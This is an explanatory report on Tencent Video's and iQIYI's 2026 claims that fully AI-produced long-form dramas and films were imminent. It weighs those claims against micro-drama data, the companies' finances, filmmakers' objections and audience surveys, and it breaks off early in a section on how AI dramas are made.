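# Tencent Video and iQIYI's plans for fully AI-produced long-form dramas

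## What Tencent Video and iQIYI said in April 2026

Tencent Video and iQIYI, the two largest video-streaming platforms in China, both buy and commission series and films. Tencent Video belongs to the internet company Tencent, and iQIYI is backed by the search company Baidu. In April 2026, the heads of the two platforms said at the same industry convention that generative AI had become good enough to make full-length drama. Tencent Video hoped to release a series and a film, both made entirely with AI, by the end of September.

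The companies use "fully AI-produced" to mean that models generate all of the images. People may still write the script, speak the lines and act out movements for software to copy onto a generated character. Chinese companies and regulators call works made with such models AIGC, short for AI-generated content.

The executives promoted AI at the 13th China Internet Audio and Video Convention, the sector's most prominent annual event, which opened in Chengdu on 15 April. It drew more than 12,000 people from over 4,000 organisations, according to People's Daily Online's *13th China Internet Audio & Video Convention kicks off* (2026). Shortly before they spoke, Cao Shumin, who heads their regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), gave a keynote that included deeper use of AI among four priorities for the coming years.

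### Sun Zhonghuai's series and film

Sun Zhonghuai is a vice-president of Tencent and the chairman of Tencent Online Video, which runs Tencent Video. The most specific account of his speech is *从短剧杀入长剧！腾讯副总裁孙忠怀：全AI长剧、电影Q3上线* (2026), a short item on the Sina news portal (新浪网). It reports Sun as saying that Tencent was making a series of ten-odd episodes and a 90-minute film, both using AI for the whole process, and that he "optimistically" expected to release them in the third quarter. He also named long AI-native works as one of four directions for the platform.

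In the main English account, *Tencent Video, iQiyi Bosses Predict First Blockbuster AI Drama* (Liu, 2026), published by the business news service Yicai, Sun makes a stronger claim. He says that a production team has already created a high-quality long-form drama with AI, and that it could come out "sometime in the next quarter". The article is otherwise less specific. It doesn't give an episode count or mention a 90-minute film.

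The dates agree, because "next quarter" said in April means the third quarter, July to September. The accounts conflict over whether one team had finished a drama or Tencent had two works still in production. A finished drama would have been much better evidence that the tools were ready.

This is hard to settle from the wording because both accounts are reporters' paraphrases. Liu's appeared on 17 April, the day after the convention closed, but it translates a Chinese speech into English, and "is making" and "has made" are easily confused in translation. The Sina item is dated 15 April in its first line, but the account that posted it did so only on 16 June. The two accounts could both be right if Sun praised one team's drama and then described Tencent's own productions. The safer, weaker reading is that long AI works were under way at Tencent Video in April and the company had not committed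 to a date. Both versions include the hedge "optimistically", so the third quarter was a hope from the start.

According to Liu, Sun said that things had moved faster than he expected. He credited teams of five to twenty people who now use AI tools to do work that used to take hundreds. Tencent calls these teams "creative squads".

### Gong Yu's claim about technical barriers

According to Liu, iQIYI's founder and chief executive, Gong Yu, said in his speech that there were no longer any technical barriers to producing long AI dramas. He added that their lighting and the smoothness of their storytelling had reached a very high level of realism.

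Gong repeated this sweeping claim, more carefully, in an interview with the China Securities Journal during the convention, saying that AI has removed the technical obstacles to making film and television (杨, 2026). The article's title, *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*, means roughly that a hit AI feature may appear this autumn. As evidence, Gong offered 16 short films that iQIYI had produced with the cinematographer Peter Pau under the name "AI Theatre". Several dozen people from outside the film industry made them, and Gong said the naked eye could hardly tell their light and texture from real photography. He also said that current tools could "basically" deliver the three things traditional film and television must have: a story that flows, characters who develop, and high-quality emotion.

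But these were shorts, so they can't support the claim that an AI-produced story holds together for 90 minutes, let alone for a season. They may well show that the images are good enough, and they do show that newcomers can make them.

杨 notes that the quality of AI work was uneven at the time and that no long AI work had yet been a real hit. Gong thought the technical obstacles were gone and a hit would only take time. But he conceded that the biggest constraint was people, because those who understood the AI tools did not know enough about film, and film-makers were not at ease with the tools. He thought this would take six months to a year to fix, so an autumn hit would be at the early end of his estimate. He also conceded that, for now, the best works might still need performance transfer, in which a real actor's movement and expression drive a generated character. His "no barriers" claim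 is therefore compatible with a good deal of human acting.

Gong's forecast of a hit was also looser than the headlines suggested. He told the interviewer, more as encouragement than as a prediction, that anyone willing to put in the effort might turn out to have made this autumn's hit. The Chinese word in the interview is *changpian*, which usually means a feature-length film. In Liu's headline, both men predict a "Blockbuster AI Drama", but the article itself uses "blockbuster feature" for Gong's forecast. Someone who read only the headline might expect a television series from iQIYI by the end of the year, when Gong may only have meant a film.

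By the summer both men were speaking more modestly. 今日热点网's *爱奇艺龚宇在北京网络视听艺术大会演讲* (2026) contains the full text of a speech Gong gave in Beijing on 24 June. He said he was still looking forward to outstanding long AI works from China. He expected a small number of long works over the summer and possibly batches of them in the fourth quarter, online and even in cinemas.

Tencent Video presented its programme for the year on the same day. *AI短剧批量泛滥，《千里江山图》这类剧才是守住长视频的基本盘* (毕 and 范, 2026) reports that Sun proposed a smaller role for AI there. Producers could use it to make the first episode of a long series quickly and cheaply, see how many viewers stayed, and then decide whether to continue. Such a pilot is useful, but making one is far less demanding than making a whole series.

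Both men had a commercial interest in their claims. Within a week of the convention, iQIYI (2026) announced the commercial launch of Nadou Pro, its AI platform for professional producers, and a plan to turn its streaming service into something closer to a social network for creators. Tencent Video released its own production tool, WorkRally, in June. If film-makers believe that long AI drama is possible, both companies gain shows as well as customers for their tools. Their claims may still be true, but this interest is a reason to wait for the finished works before believing what they said.

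### Why the length matters

Chinese platforms sort scripted video by length, and the April claims are hard to understand without knowing the categories. A micro-drama, or *duanju*, is a serial made for phones. China Daily (2025) describes vertical episodes of 90 seconds to a few minutes, with fast and addictive plots. A long-form drama is an ordinary television series, with episodes of about 40 minutes. A web feature film (*wangluo gushipian*) is released on a streaming platform and runs for about an hour or more. Tencent Video gives web feature films their own section in its yearly programme, and iQIYI has since released one made with AI.

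Sun's 90-minute film would fall into the last group if Tencent released it online, and his series belongs with the long-form dramas. A series of twelve 40-minute episodes would run for eight hours.

Total running time was not the difficulty. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, an AI serial about modern soldiers who land in medieval China. It started in August 2026 and grew to 1,000 episodes of just under two minutes each, which could total more than thirty hours. Six people made it, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. Another AI serial, *Guixu*, came out in May with twelve episodes of around eight minutes each, or about an hour and a half in total, the length of Sun's film. Its creator worked alone and had no film training.

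A feature film has to sustain its story for much longer without a break than a micro-drama, which stops every couple of minutes, usually on a hook. Micro-drama makers can also use viewer feedback to adjust later episodes as they produce them; the team behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty* made about 100 a week. A feature film can't be adjusted this way. Its faces, voices and rooms have to stay consistent across many separately generated shots over 40 or 90 unbroken minutes, and its plot has to pay off things it set up half an hour earlier. Xinhua notes that a polished two-minute episode doesn't prove AI can sustain a full-length narrative. Changing faces and shifting backgrounds quickly break viewers' immersion.

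iQIYI's own management puts the line at 20 minutes. Yang Haitao, a senior vice-president, told an industry meeting in Beijing on 5 November that stories longer than this were becoming the watershed for AI, as the newspaper Beijing Daily reported in 北京日报's *“AI+影视”话题引发业界热议，“打动观众的依然是情感和戏剧本身”* (2026). Past that length, he said, a production needs characters who keep their looks, a coherent story, control over emotion and style, and a workflow that connects every stage, and it cannot do without any of the four.

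Yang's statement does not quite retract what Gong, his chief executive, said in April, because Gong was talking about technical obstacles and Yang about the abilities of a whole production system. Still, if the technical barriers were already gone, it is odd to place a watershed seven months later, since keeping a character's appearance consistent is at least partly a technical problem.

### The flood of AI micro-dramas

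Micro-dramas were booming when Sun and Gong spoke. According to figures from the convention, micro-drama users spent 129 minutes a day watching them in December 2025, more than long-video users spent watching long videos. Yang's newspaper reported that about 1,200 new micro-dramas appeared every day in April. The chairman of one producer, Dianzhong Technology, predicted ten times as many a year later.

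Xinhua reports that Cao gave the regulator's count in early November, saying that China had released around 550,000 micro and short dramas in the first ten months of 2026 and that AI had made more than 94% of them. The total was 17 times that for all of 2025, which implies about 32,000 titles that year. The 2026 figure averages about 1,800 a day.

The industry's own association counts differently. 闫 (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, gives figures from the China Netcasting Services Association for the first half of the year:

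| Period in 2026 | All micro-dramas | AI-generated | Live-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 128,000 | 122,000 | about 6,000 |
| Second quarter | 239,000 | 153,000 | 86,000 |

These numbers conflict with the regulator's. If AI made more than 94% of 550,000 titles, then fewer than 33,000 were live-action in the whole ten months, but the association counted 86,000 in one quarter. With 92,000 live-action titles by the end of June, the AI share for the ten months could be at most about 83%. Perhaps the two bodies define the category differently, or one counts titles that the other leaves out. The exact share is therefore doubtful, but the scale is clearly large. Even on the association's figures, AI accounted for 275,000 titles in six months and more than 95% of all releases in the quarter before Sun and Gong spoke.

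In February, Tencent Video opened a platform called Fire Dragon for *manju* (comic-dramas), which are micro-dramas in the style of comics or animation. By late June, according to 财经网's *行业进入转身关键期 腾讯视频以精品+AI双驱重构长视频生态* (2026), it had released 70,000 *manju* and was adding more than 1,000 a day from over 20,000 studios and individual creators. By the start of the third quarter, the company therefore had plenty of experience with AI serials, but nearly all of it was in a format where a story has to hold together for only a few minutes.

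Tencent Video also had a little experience with longer work. It had carried an AI film, *Tai Sui*, in 2025, so the film that Sun announced in April would not be its first AI film.

Sun had already told filmmakers that they must learn to use AI, at the main forum of the Hainan Island International Film Festival on 4 December 2025, as shown in a clip from the video agency Newsflare. Late that year he also forecast that AI would lead, or be deeply involved in, 10 to 30% of long-form work within one to two years. In Chengdu he recalled a "radical prediction" from the same period that the following twelve months would be the critical window for AI-generated feature dramas.

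The forecast of 10 to 30% is easier to meet than it sounds, because "deeply involved" could cover a costume drama with real actors and AI-generated battles. A platform could reach 10% without releasing any fully AI-produced series. In April, Sun described something much narrower, a long series and a film made with AI at every stage, and he specified a quarter for them.

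## The platforms' case for fully AI-made dramas

Tencent Video and iQIYI grew by paying for a limited number of expensive shows and hoping some would be hits. Sun and Gong now think AI makes drama so cheap that a platform should instead back a very large number of small teams and save its big budgets for a few titles. Fully AI-produced series are the boldest part of this plan, though much of it would work without them.

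### The argument

The platforms' case begins with image quality. If viewers can't tell generated light and texture from photography, a producer can get a convincing image without building a set or hiring a camera crew. iQIYI could point to its "AI Theatre" shorts, all released within eight months, as Bi (2026) reported in *iQIYI charts AI-powered future at World Conference 2026*.

On labour, Sun thinks a creative squad can replace hundreds of people because jobs merge. According to Liu's account of his speech, one person can now handle scenes that used to need separate specialists in art direction, lighting and visual effects. Gong told Yang that he used to warn his son, a recent directing graduate, not to expect to shoot anything for ten years because films cost too much. The son is now making a feature with AI.

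Gong sums up the economics in what he calls the "one-one-two" law. He says the cost of a work falls by one order of magnitude, to a tenth or even a twentieth of what it was. The number of creators rises by at least one order of magnitude, and the number of works by at least two, to 100 or 200 times the old figure.

Both men conclude that platforms can take less risk if trial versions cost little, because they can test stories before paying for them in full and drop those that don't work. Gong pointed out that a film can cost 60 or 70 million yuan and fail commercially after one day in cinemas. If small teams can make the trials, the platform's main job becomes finding good teams. Sun called working with creators Tencent Video's most important task, and he expected a small team to make the next Chinese show that succeeds abroad.

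This argument doesn't require AI shows to be better than ordinary ones, or even as good. Suppose an expensive series has a one-in-five chance of being a hit. Ten series at a tenth of the cost offer the same chance of at least one hit if each has odds of only about 2%. (These numbers are invented, but they show how much failure the plan can absorb.)

Making many cheap dramas works only if a cheap hit is worth about as much as an expensive one and the failures are independent of each other. If viewers reject AI dramas for a shared reason, such as stiff acting, making a hundred of them doesn't help much.

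### What "no technical barriers" could mean

Gong's best-known claim could mean at least three things:

1. A team can now finish a long drama with AI.
2. The finished drama can be as good as a live-action one.
3. A team can make it without human performers.

He called a hit a matter of time, which supports the claim that a team can finish a fully AI-made drama.

He made a strong claim about the quality of the images and a weaker one about drama, which he said the tools could "basically" handle. But at iQIYI's annual conference on 20 April, days after the Chengdu convention, he admitted that works with complete and moving stories were still relatively rare. Zhang (2026), in *iQiyi Overhauls Content Strategy With AI-Driven Creator Ecosystem*, reports that he called this a "last half-kilometer" problem. He said much of the existing AI work was in genres that depend on spectacle, such as science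 fiction and fantasy.

The two statements are compatible if the tools are good enough but their users still lack the skills to make good dramas with them. This is Gong's view, as he blamed a shortage of people who know both film and AI. The explanation is convenient for a company that sells the software, and it is hard to test from outside because any weak AI drama could be blamed on its makers. It would be much more convincing if experienced directors consistently produced strong work with the same tools.

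Gong told Yang that more dramas would be able to do without performers, since younger viewers may accept AI characters more readily as stylised looks become common. He did not claim that the best dramas could already do so. His forecast depends on viewers' tastes, so better software alone would not make it come true.

"No technical barriers" is defensible if it means that a skilled team can finish a long AI drama with convincing images. This is a much weaker claim than the phrase suggests, but it may be enough for the business plan, because a production that records an actor and generates everything else still avoids most of the cost of sets and locations. But the plan does need quality, because iQIYI and Tencent Video ask viewers to pay.

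### Sun's squeezed middle

Sun is less optimistic about the market than about the tools. 新浪网 reports that he said in Chengdu that the supply of content would grow ten- or a hundredfold while viewers' attention would not keep pace. He expected the market to split, with a higher bar for premium work at the top and more creative squads at the bottom. Medium-sized industrial productions would be caught in between, too expensive to compete with the squads and not distinctive enough to compete with the best.

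His four directions for Tencent Video follow from this:

- open the company's AI production tools to outside teams
- explore long works that are AI-native
- reform revenue sharing so that squads keep earning over the life of a work
- open up Tencent's intellectual property, so that small teams can join in developing it without a heavy commitment

Only one of the four arguments is specific to long AI dramas. The other three would also make sense for a platform full of AI micro-dramas, or for one where small teams used AI to help with live-action shoots.

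Gong is more optimistic about demand. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. He argues that cheaper drama will likewise lead people to watch far more of it, and that the industry will grow enormously. By his own numbers it would have to grow, because making a hundred times as many works at a tenth of the cost each would raise total production spending tenfold. Even at a twentieth of the cost, spending would rise fivefold.

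Somebody has to pay for that, and Sun's premise is a problem for Gong's. Coal use rose because cheap steam power had many new uses, whereas viewers have only so much time in an evening. Cheap drama could still win time from games or social media and serve small audiences that nobody served before, but a hundredfold increase in works can't bring anything close to a hundredfold increase in viewing.

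Early evidence from micro-dramas favours Sun. *长视频平台终于集体打响AI反击战* (李, 2026) cites an industry guide's figures for this year's Spring Festival season. Platforms released about fifty AI micro-dramas for every live-action one, yet the live-action titles drew 25 times as many views in total, or roughly 1,250 times as many per title. Selection explains part of the gap, since the AI total includes many works made with very little effort, but volume alone clearly did not bring viewers. Gong himself said in June that AI micro-dramas still lacked a landmark work that had stayed with people.

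### The AI first episode, and the promise of big shows

At Tencent Video's June presentation in Shanghai, Sun put more weight on risk. He told producers that everyone in the room had felt the pressure, as the number of series in development and on air was falling and so was investment across the industry. *电视剧制作如何降本增效？腾讯孙忠怀谈行业“转身”* (龚卫锋, 2026) reports his remedy as "verify first, then invest". In Sun's view, lower costs let a company survive, but it needs a higher success rate to grow.

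His proposal to test a series with an AI-made first episode would give a platform viewing figures before anyone books a studio. Tencent Video had good reason to care about openings, because its own research found that 82% of viewers now choose series cautiously and look closely at word of mouth. The shares of viewers who give up within the first half hour or after one episode keep rising, according to *腾讯视频的“转身”* (程, 2026).

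This is probably the most persuasive part of the platforms' case. The episode only has to be good enough to show whether the premise works, and the final series can be entirely live-action.

But the test can't show whether the ending works. Sun also said successful shows share artistic quality, true feeling with insight into people, and scarce talent such as top actors, directors and writers. An AI pilot leaves out the star, so if viewers abandon it, a producer can't easily tell whether they disliked the story or missed the actor. The method should therefore work best for shows that depend on plot, and it could lead producers to reject good quiet dramas that depend on performance.

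Sun then reassured the producers that big projects would continue. He argued that the easier it becomes for everyone to make content, the more a platform needs flagship works that define its taste. His example was *The Irishman*, the Martin Scorsese film that Netflix paid for. 毕 and 范 quote him as saying that Tencent Video and its rivals would make such works every year, within their means. The programme supported this, with more than 120 titles and nearly thirty crews presenting their productions.

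"Within their means" is a significant qualification in a shrinking industry, and Sun gave no budget. He also expected production companies to divide. Some would have top-level resources and several squads of their own, while others would rely on the flexibility and low costs of squads. Firms that mainly assemble talent packages for each project, with no lasting ties to artists, would struggle.

Tencent Video still planned to offer mid-tier shows, however. Its chief content officer, Wang Juan, described a mix of top titles and mid-tier works that outside creators would supply and algorithms would recommend, according to 程. The mid-tier works would also help the platform discover new writers, directors and actors. Sun expects mid-sized production to shrink, though there would still be shows for a mid-sized audience.

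### Gong's open platform

Gong goes further than Sun. In April he announced a platform, similar to a social network, where creators would decide what to make, pay for it themselves, upload it and compete for viewers. iQIYI would supply the technology and distribution, set basic rules and stop making most editorial decisions.

He reasons that a team of editors can choose among a few hundred projects a year, but can't sensibly choose among a hundred times as many or match them to every viewer's taste. He told 杨 that the change would bring five benefits: more varied content, opportunities for young creators, creators who own their intellectual property, fairer returns, and direct contact between creators and fans. Ownership is perhaps the biggest change, because iQIYI keeps the rights to the shows it finances.

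Gong's model shifts risk to creators along with the rights. If a drama flops, the people who made it bear most of the loss, whereas iQIYI bears it under central commissioning. The slogan that platforms should "find and fund" small teams therefore fits Tencent better than iQIYI, which offers training, subsidies and some funding opportunities but generally expects creators to pay for their own projects. Tencent is moving in the same direction, though. Its chief operating officer, Ma Yankun, said in June that sharing revenue also meant, to some extent, sharing risk.

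iQIYI isn't giving up its own shows either. It plans a limited number of premium titles and a much smaller in-house share. In November, Gong told analysts that traditional long-form film and television was still the company's foundation. 冬 (2026), in *爱奇艺重回Non-GAAP运营盈利*, reports that iQIYI had about 20 long dramas in production and that nearly all of them combined live action with AI. Seven months after the "no barriers" speech, the company was using AI on its main dramas mostly alongside cameras and actors.

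The open model did bring in supply. In the third quarter, iQIYI released more than three times as many long-form titles under revenue sharing as in the quarter before. Revenue from such titles and the time people spent watching them rose by double-digit percentages, so neither doubled. One quarter proves little because new titles need time to earn, but the results fit Sun's prediction that works would multiply much faster than attention.

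### Shrinking revenue

iQIYI needed a cheaper way to make shows. Its revenue fell by 8.3% in 2024 and 6.6% in 2025, and its operating profit dropped by 87.4% in 2025, according to 何 (2026), in *爱奇艺，再不努力就退了*. Over the first nine months of 2026, revenue fell by another 9.6% and the company made an operating loss of 375 million yuan. The third quarter looked like this:

| iQIYI, third quarter of 2026 | Amount (yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
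|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 6.01 billion | down 10% |
| Membership revenue | 3.97 billion | down 6% |
| Advertising revenue | 1.28 billion | up 3% |
| Content costs | 3.52 billion | down 13% |
| Operating loss | 41.9 million | was 121.8 million |
| Net loss | 173.3 million | was 248.9 million |

Membership revenue was the lowest since late 2020 and nearly 30% below its peak in early 2023, when the crime series *The Knockout* was a huge hit. iQIYI still returned to a small adjusted operating profit of 25 million yuan, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *爱奇艺Q3营收60.1亿元同比降10%，净亏损收窄至1.733亿元* (2026). It did so by spending roughly 530 million yuan less on content, which made up for most of a 670 million yuan drop in revenue. Fewer in-house shows and more revenue sharing both reduce upfront spending, so the figures can't show how much AI saved.

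iQIYI's shares fell 17.9% to $0.68 on the day of the results. They had closed below $1 for 25 trading days in a row, and Nasdaq issues a delisting warning after 30.

Tencent Video's position is harder to see because it is a small part of a very large company. Tencent reported group revenue of 207.3 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, up 8% and about 34 times iQIYI's. Paid subscriptions fell by 5% to 253 million, but that count covers all of Tencent's subscription services. Sun's remarks in June are better evidence that the video business was under strain. Unlike iQIYI, Tencent can afford to lose money on long AI drama for years. This may be why Gong was the one who promised to remake his whole platform.

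Both companies are losing viewers' time to Hongguo, a free micro-drama app from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. 何 reports that people spent an average of 832 billion minutes a month on it in July and August, 3.8 times the total for iQIYI, Tencent Video and their rival Youku. 何 argues that AI and revenue sharing ease cost pressure but don't change this habit, particularly since most of iQIYI's AI works still require a membership. The objection is strong because cheaper production helps a platform survive on less revenue, but it won't win subscribers back unless the new shows are worth paying for when Hongguo is free.

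## Why filmmakers and investors are more cautious

Many of the people who add caveats to the April claims work with AI themselves and agree that a small team can now use it to finish an hour-long film. But the filmmakers among them think a good long film still takes people trained in writing, directing and editing. Others worry about money, since a producer's competitors can all use the same tool to make drama cheaply.

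### Why length favours trained filmmakers

Li Zhichao produced two AI films set in the world of *Soul Ferry*, a popular supernatural web series, and iQIYI released both in August. He worked as an assistant director, an editor and, for more than ten years, a screenwriter before taking charge of AI at the production company Changxin Media. At an industry meeting in September, he said that AI had lowered the threshold for creating work, but not for creating good work (阿po, 2026, *AI越升级，为什么越需要影视人*). He called the result "content inflation", meaning that when everyone can generate video, a work has to be better than before to stand out.

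Li says that on a film set, a director with a weak visual sense can ask the cinematographer how to shoot a scene, or watch the actors run through it before deciding. With AI, the director has to turn the decision straight into an image. Telling the person who generates the shots to "try something" can, he says, use up a whole day and produce nothing usable. If he is right, small teams need better directors than large crews do, because they have fewer experts to make up for a director's weaknesses.

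Short works are more forgiving. 陆娜 (2026), in *一个月连上三部，AI长片在今年夏天走入拐点*, notes that fast cutting, music and spectacle can hide weak acting and storytelling in a short. Micro-dramas also follow well-tested formulas, such as a hook in the first five seconds. Zhou Jiayi of TapNow, which makes AI production tools, told the September meeting that nearly automatic production lines were appearing for micro-dramas, but that nobody should expect to make a longer work with one click. Software can follow a formula, but choices such as letting a scene run slowly are much harder to automate because they depend on the particular story.

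Liu Chi, a commercial director with more than ten years' experience, thinks a producer can't speed up the script by hiring more people to generate images. She says in 全天候科技's *大批AI影视剧要上桌了* (2026) that a good script can take ten years or two months, but never two days. Six people made her 45-minute animated film *Qiri Fusheng* in about six weeks. Generation and post-production took about three of those weeks, so doubling the speed of both would have saved only about a week and a half.

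Her own film is also slight evidence against her view. It went from script to finished work in less than the two months she allows for a good script alone, and it still won best feature in the AI section of this year's Beijing International Film Festival. But the film is 45 minutes long, about one episode of a television series, and a season would need ten or more scripts that fit together.

Guo Jingyu, who founded Changxin and supervised the *Soul Ferry* films, says they are films first and AI second, and that the only change was that AI replaced the camera. 中国青年报 (2026) reported in *真来了！首部全AI生成电影《灵魂摆渡》将定档* that he had objected in April to people praising AI work for looking real and having attractive characters, because he thought neither was a measure of a good film. He cited *Nezha*, the animated hit whose hero looks odd and even ugly at first but grows on viewers because of his character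 and story. By Guo's standard, the photographic look of iQIYI's shorts, Gong's main evidence that month, is a poor indication of whether they were good.

Guo expected writers who can create original stories to become the industry's most important workers. He also thought AI could not yet handle drama that depends on everyday life, distinctive personalities and a lot of real detail, which includes much of what Chinese television does best.

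Long Yitong, an art student whose studio worked on Tencent Video's *Tai Sui*, compares AI to the camera, saying that anyone can press the shutter but few become photographers. She isn't very worried about the growing supply of AI work, because few teams can keep finishing medium-length and long works. She calls the mass production of comic-dramas "AI Foxconn", after the electronics manufacturer.

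The comparison is good, but Gong could accept it and still defend his plan. If a hundred times as many people take up photography, there will probably be more good photographers, even if most of the new ones are bad. His plan requires more good filmmakers, even if they make up a smaller share of the total. The filmmakers' argument undermines it only if newcomers almost never reach the standard that long-form work requires.

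There is some evidence that newcomers can make hits, but only up to roughly the length at which the dispute begins. A creator called A Yan, with no background in film or animation, made a 20-minute work alone and got more than 4.5 million likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *Guixu*, also by a lone newcomer, was longer in total but came in short episodes. Li, Guo and Liu have an obvious interest in believing that their training still matters, but a hit of 60 or 90 continuous minutes by people without such training would be much better evidence against their view than that interest is.

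The platforms' staff mostly agree with the filmmakers. Cao Rui, who works on AI for Tencent Video's revenue-sharing dramas, told the September meeting that AI strengthens execution but can't turn a mediocre story into a good one. Hao Cheng, an AI specialist at the rival platform Mango TV, told Yang that viewers are always paying for the ability to tell a story. He said formulaic work comes from people who let AI fill in blanks they should have filled themselves.

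They disagree mainly about how fast the skill will spread. Gong's estimate of six months to a year seems plausible for experienced directors learning new software, but much too short for software people learning to direct. Platforms may privately agree. Long quotes an unnamed platform executive saying that most AI creators fall short of the industry's professional standards and have mainly benefited from a new technology. She also says that independent AI studios rarely win approval for a feature unless an established film team backs them. Her own studio now works with professional directors.

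### No extra money for an AI label

全天候科技, citing an unnamed interviewee, calls the commercial objection the "premium paradox". Low costs let more people enter the market, and viewers will pay for a good story but won't necessarily pay more because AI made it. A producer who cuts costs before everyone else keeps the savings. Once every competitor has the same tools, buyers have more choice, so the producer has to share the savings with them or spend the money to attract attention.

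Some in the industry expect a very unequal outcome. Chen Ruiqing, the chairman of Dianzhong Technology, told Yang's newspaper that leading companies would take more than 70% of the micro-drama market and leave 99% of the people in the business to compete for the rest. Long drama could turn out differently, but it faces the same shortage of attention that Sun described.

AI tools are improving quickly, which adds a risk that ordinary productions don't have. Chen Xing, who runs a media company in Beijing, advises finishing an AI project within two months of approval. After that, new models may force a team to redo its early footage, and viewers may no longer find the images impressive by the release date. This advice is hard to reconcile with Liu's, because a script that takes two months to write would use up the whole period. A producer can avoid this conflict by finishing the script before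 approval, but that means paying for writing long before there is any footage to show.

Bona Film Group spent more than two years on *Sanxingdui*, the first AI-made feature in Chinese cinemas. Its chief executive, Jiang Defu, described redoing footage each time a better model came out. The film opened on 23 October to nearly empty cinemas, averaging 1.2 people per screening on its best day, according to *首部AI电影进院线* (李莹, 2026).

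Investors paid a premium for the AI label, at least for a while. Bona's shares rose by the daily limit on three trading days in the weeks before the film's release. They fell by the limit on the first trading day after the opening weekend, then rose by the limit again a week later on good news about AI comic-dramas. One shareholder, Dong Zhihao, sold on the day the film opened and told 李莹 that the market had mostly been trading on the concept.

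*Sanxingdui* shows that novelty alone doesn't fill a cinema, but not that the AI label drove people away, because they had other reasons to miss it. Bona finished the final version only a week before the opening and sent cinemas the release notice that same day, and viewers complained about lip movements and a look that switched between animation and live action. The film's producer, Quji Xiaojiang, replied that one work can't decide the future of AI film. That is fair, but *第一个花千万、用AI做电影的老板，交了大学费* (陈浩, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI features in general: companies can now make, license and deliver them, but the films have not attracted paying viewers or good word of mouth.

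Other investors see the same low costs as a reason to back more projects. One told 陆娜 that modest AI features each have a good chance of recovering their costs from a core audience, so investors can fund many of them instead of gambling on a few hits. The director Chen Youxue values AI's flexibility more than its low cost. He can put together a rough version of a whole feature within a month, show it to investors, and then either add real performances where they would help or stop before spending more. He estimates that about 30% of the early footage can be used in the finished film. A rough version of the whole story is more useful than Sun's AI first episode because it can show whether the ending works.

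The platforms can also reply that the paradox is mainly a problem for producers. If producers compete harder, iQIYI and Tencent Video should be able to buy shows for less, and they gain even if no viewer pays extra. But rival services, including Hongguo, can buy the same cheap shows, which weakens this argument.

iQIYI offered a 20% bonus for AI works, on top of their revenue share, until the end of 2026. The bonus is a sensible way to attract early work, but earnings from this period will overstate what viewers alone would support.

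### Whether viewers want generated actors

Film critics also object to the acting, which better scripts wouldn't fix. Li Bin, a professor at the Beijing Film Academy, says that AI actors in shorts have similar faces and perform by rote, and that their eyes and small facial movements fall far short of a real actor's. Song Fangjin, a screenwriter and critic, doesn't think technology can reproduce the way good actors respond to each other in the moment and draw on their own lives. Rao Shuguang, the head of the China Film Critics Association, called AI acting mechanical imitation so far. All three spoke to 李霆钧 and 赵丽 (2026) for *“AI演员”新现象观察*. Several well-known actors agreed with them.

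Li Bin's criticism is about quality, so better models could resolve it. He made it before the summer's long works came out. Song's criticism is harder to test because viewers see only the face on the screen, not what caused its expression. It also applies less to performance transfer, where a real actor listens and responds.

A more recent commentary, China News Service's *从“流量依赖”到“内容回归”* (2026), still found similar faces, stiff expressions and a patched-together feel in long AI dramas in late November. It also reported that careless use of AI in the opening titles of a top-tier series could provoke a viewer boycott, but gave no figures.

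The surveys available come from the United States, and they show that people object much more to generated performers than to AI in general:

- Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found the greatest discomfort with digital replicas of actors and fully synthetic performers. About a third of people were indifferent to each use. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI for visual effects, by 10 percentage points, and for animation, by 7.
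- In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), a poll of 1,106 adults, 61% accepted AI-generated visual effects and 21% did not. On making an actor look younger, 38% accepted it and 40% did not.
- In a National Research Group survey that TheWrap reported, 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% said they already were.

These answers may not apply in China, where viewers have far more experience of AI drama. People also don't always watch what they say they will. The *Soul Ferry* films, for example, do what YouGov asked about by making the original cast look young again. When iQIYI announced the project in April, many people online said they could hardly accept it. But after the release, the first score on the review site Douban was 7.8 out of 10, not far below the original series' average of just over 8.

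This is encouraging for the platforms, but the films had a ready-made audience and kept the actors' own voices. Guo chose a familiar series so that viewers would accept the story first and the technology afterwards. People who disliked the idea may also have stayed away and given no score. *Qitan*, an AI web feature film that iQIYI released in July, had no such series behind it. Its makers had feared that viewers would find the characters eerie, but many commenters took them for real actors. That suggests the images can look real, but comments from viewers who didn't know they were watching AI don't show whether those viewers would mind it.

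The American figures for animation give some support to Gong's forecast about stylised characters and younger viewers. But Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) found the sharpest differences in willingness to watch or hear AI-assisted work among young people, so he can't treat them as one market.

### The questions in dispute

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. They part on five questions of fact:

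1. **Can the tools hold a story together past 20 minutes, and how much repair does it take?** Gong says the technical barriers are gone. Filmmakers say that people still have to check every scene.
2. **Who made the long works that came out, and how much did AI do?** Successful features by newcomers would support Gong. If nearly all the good ones came from trained crews using real performances, Li and Guo would look right.
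3. **Do long AI dramas recover their costs without bonuses from the platforms?** They would also have to keep doing so as more competitors arrive.
4. **Will viewers choose and finish them without a familiar title, knowing that AI made the images?** *Soul Ferry* had the title, and some of *Qitan*'s viewers didn't know.
5. **How many people do they still need?** Sun says a small squad is enough. He Bo, a vice-president of Wannian Pictures, says most of the savings come from locations, travel, lodging and long schedules, while directors, writers, cinematographers and editors keep their jobs but spend less time on each project.

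## How a long AI drama is made and where the tools fail

Seedance 2.5, a video model that ByteDance launched in July 2026, can generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A 90-minute film is 180 times as long, so makers of long AI dramas produce hundreds or thousands of separate clips, and much of their work goes into making them look like parts of one film.

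### Before the first clip

Production starts with a script, as in conventional filmmaking. *跟着抽卡师学“抽卡”* (郑维维, 2026) follows the whole process at Huiyuan, a Hangzhou studio that moved from cinema films to AI comic-dramas. Qiu Yijie, the studio's head of production, considers choosing the script the most important step, because AI can generate the images but can't judge whether the story is good. Once the outline is ready, the director writes a shot-by-shot script that sets where the characters stand, how the camera moves and how the emotion builds.

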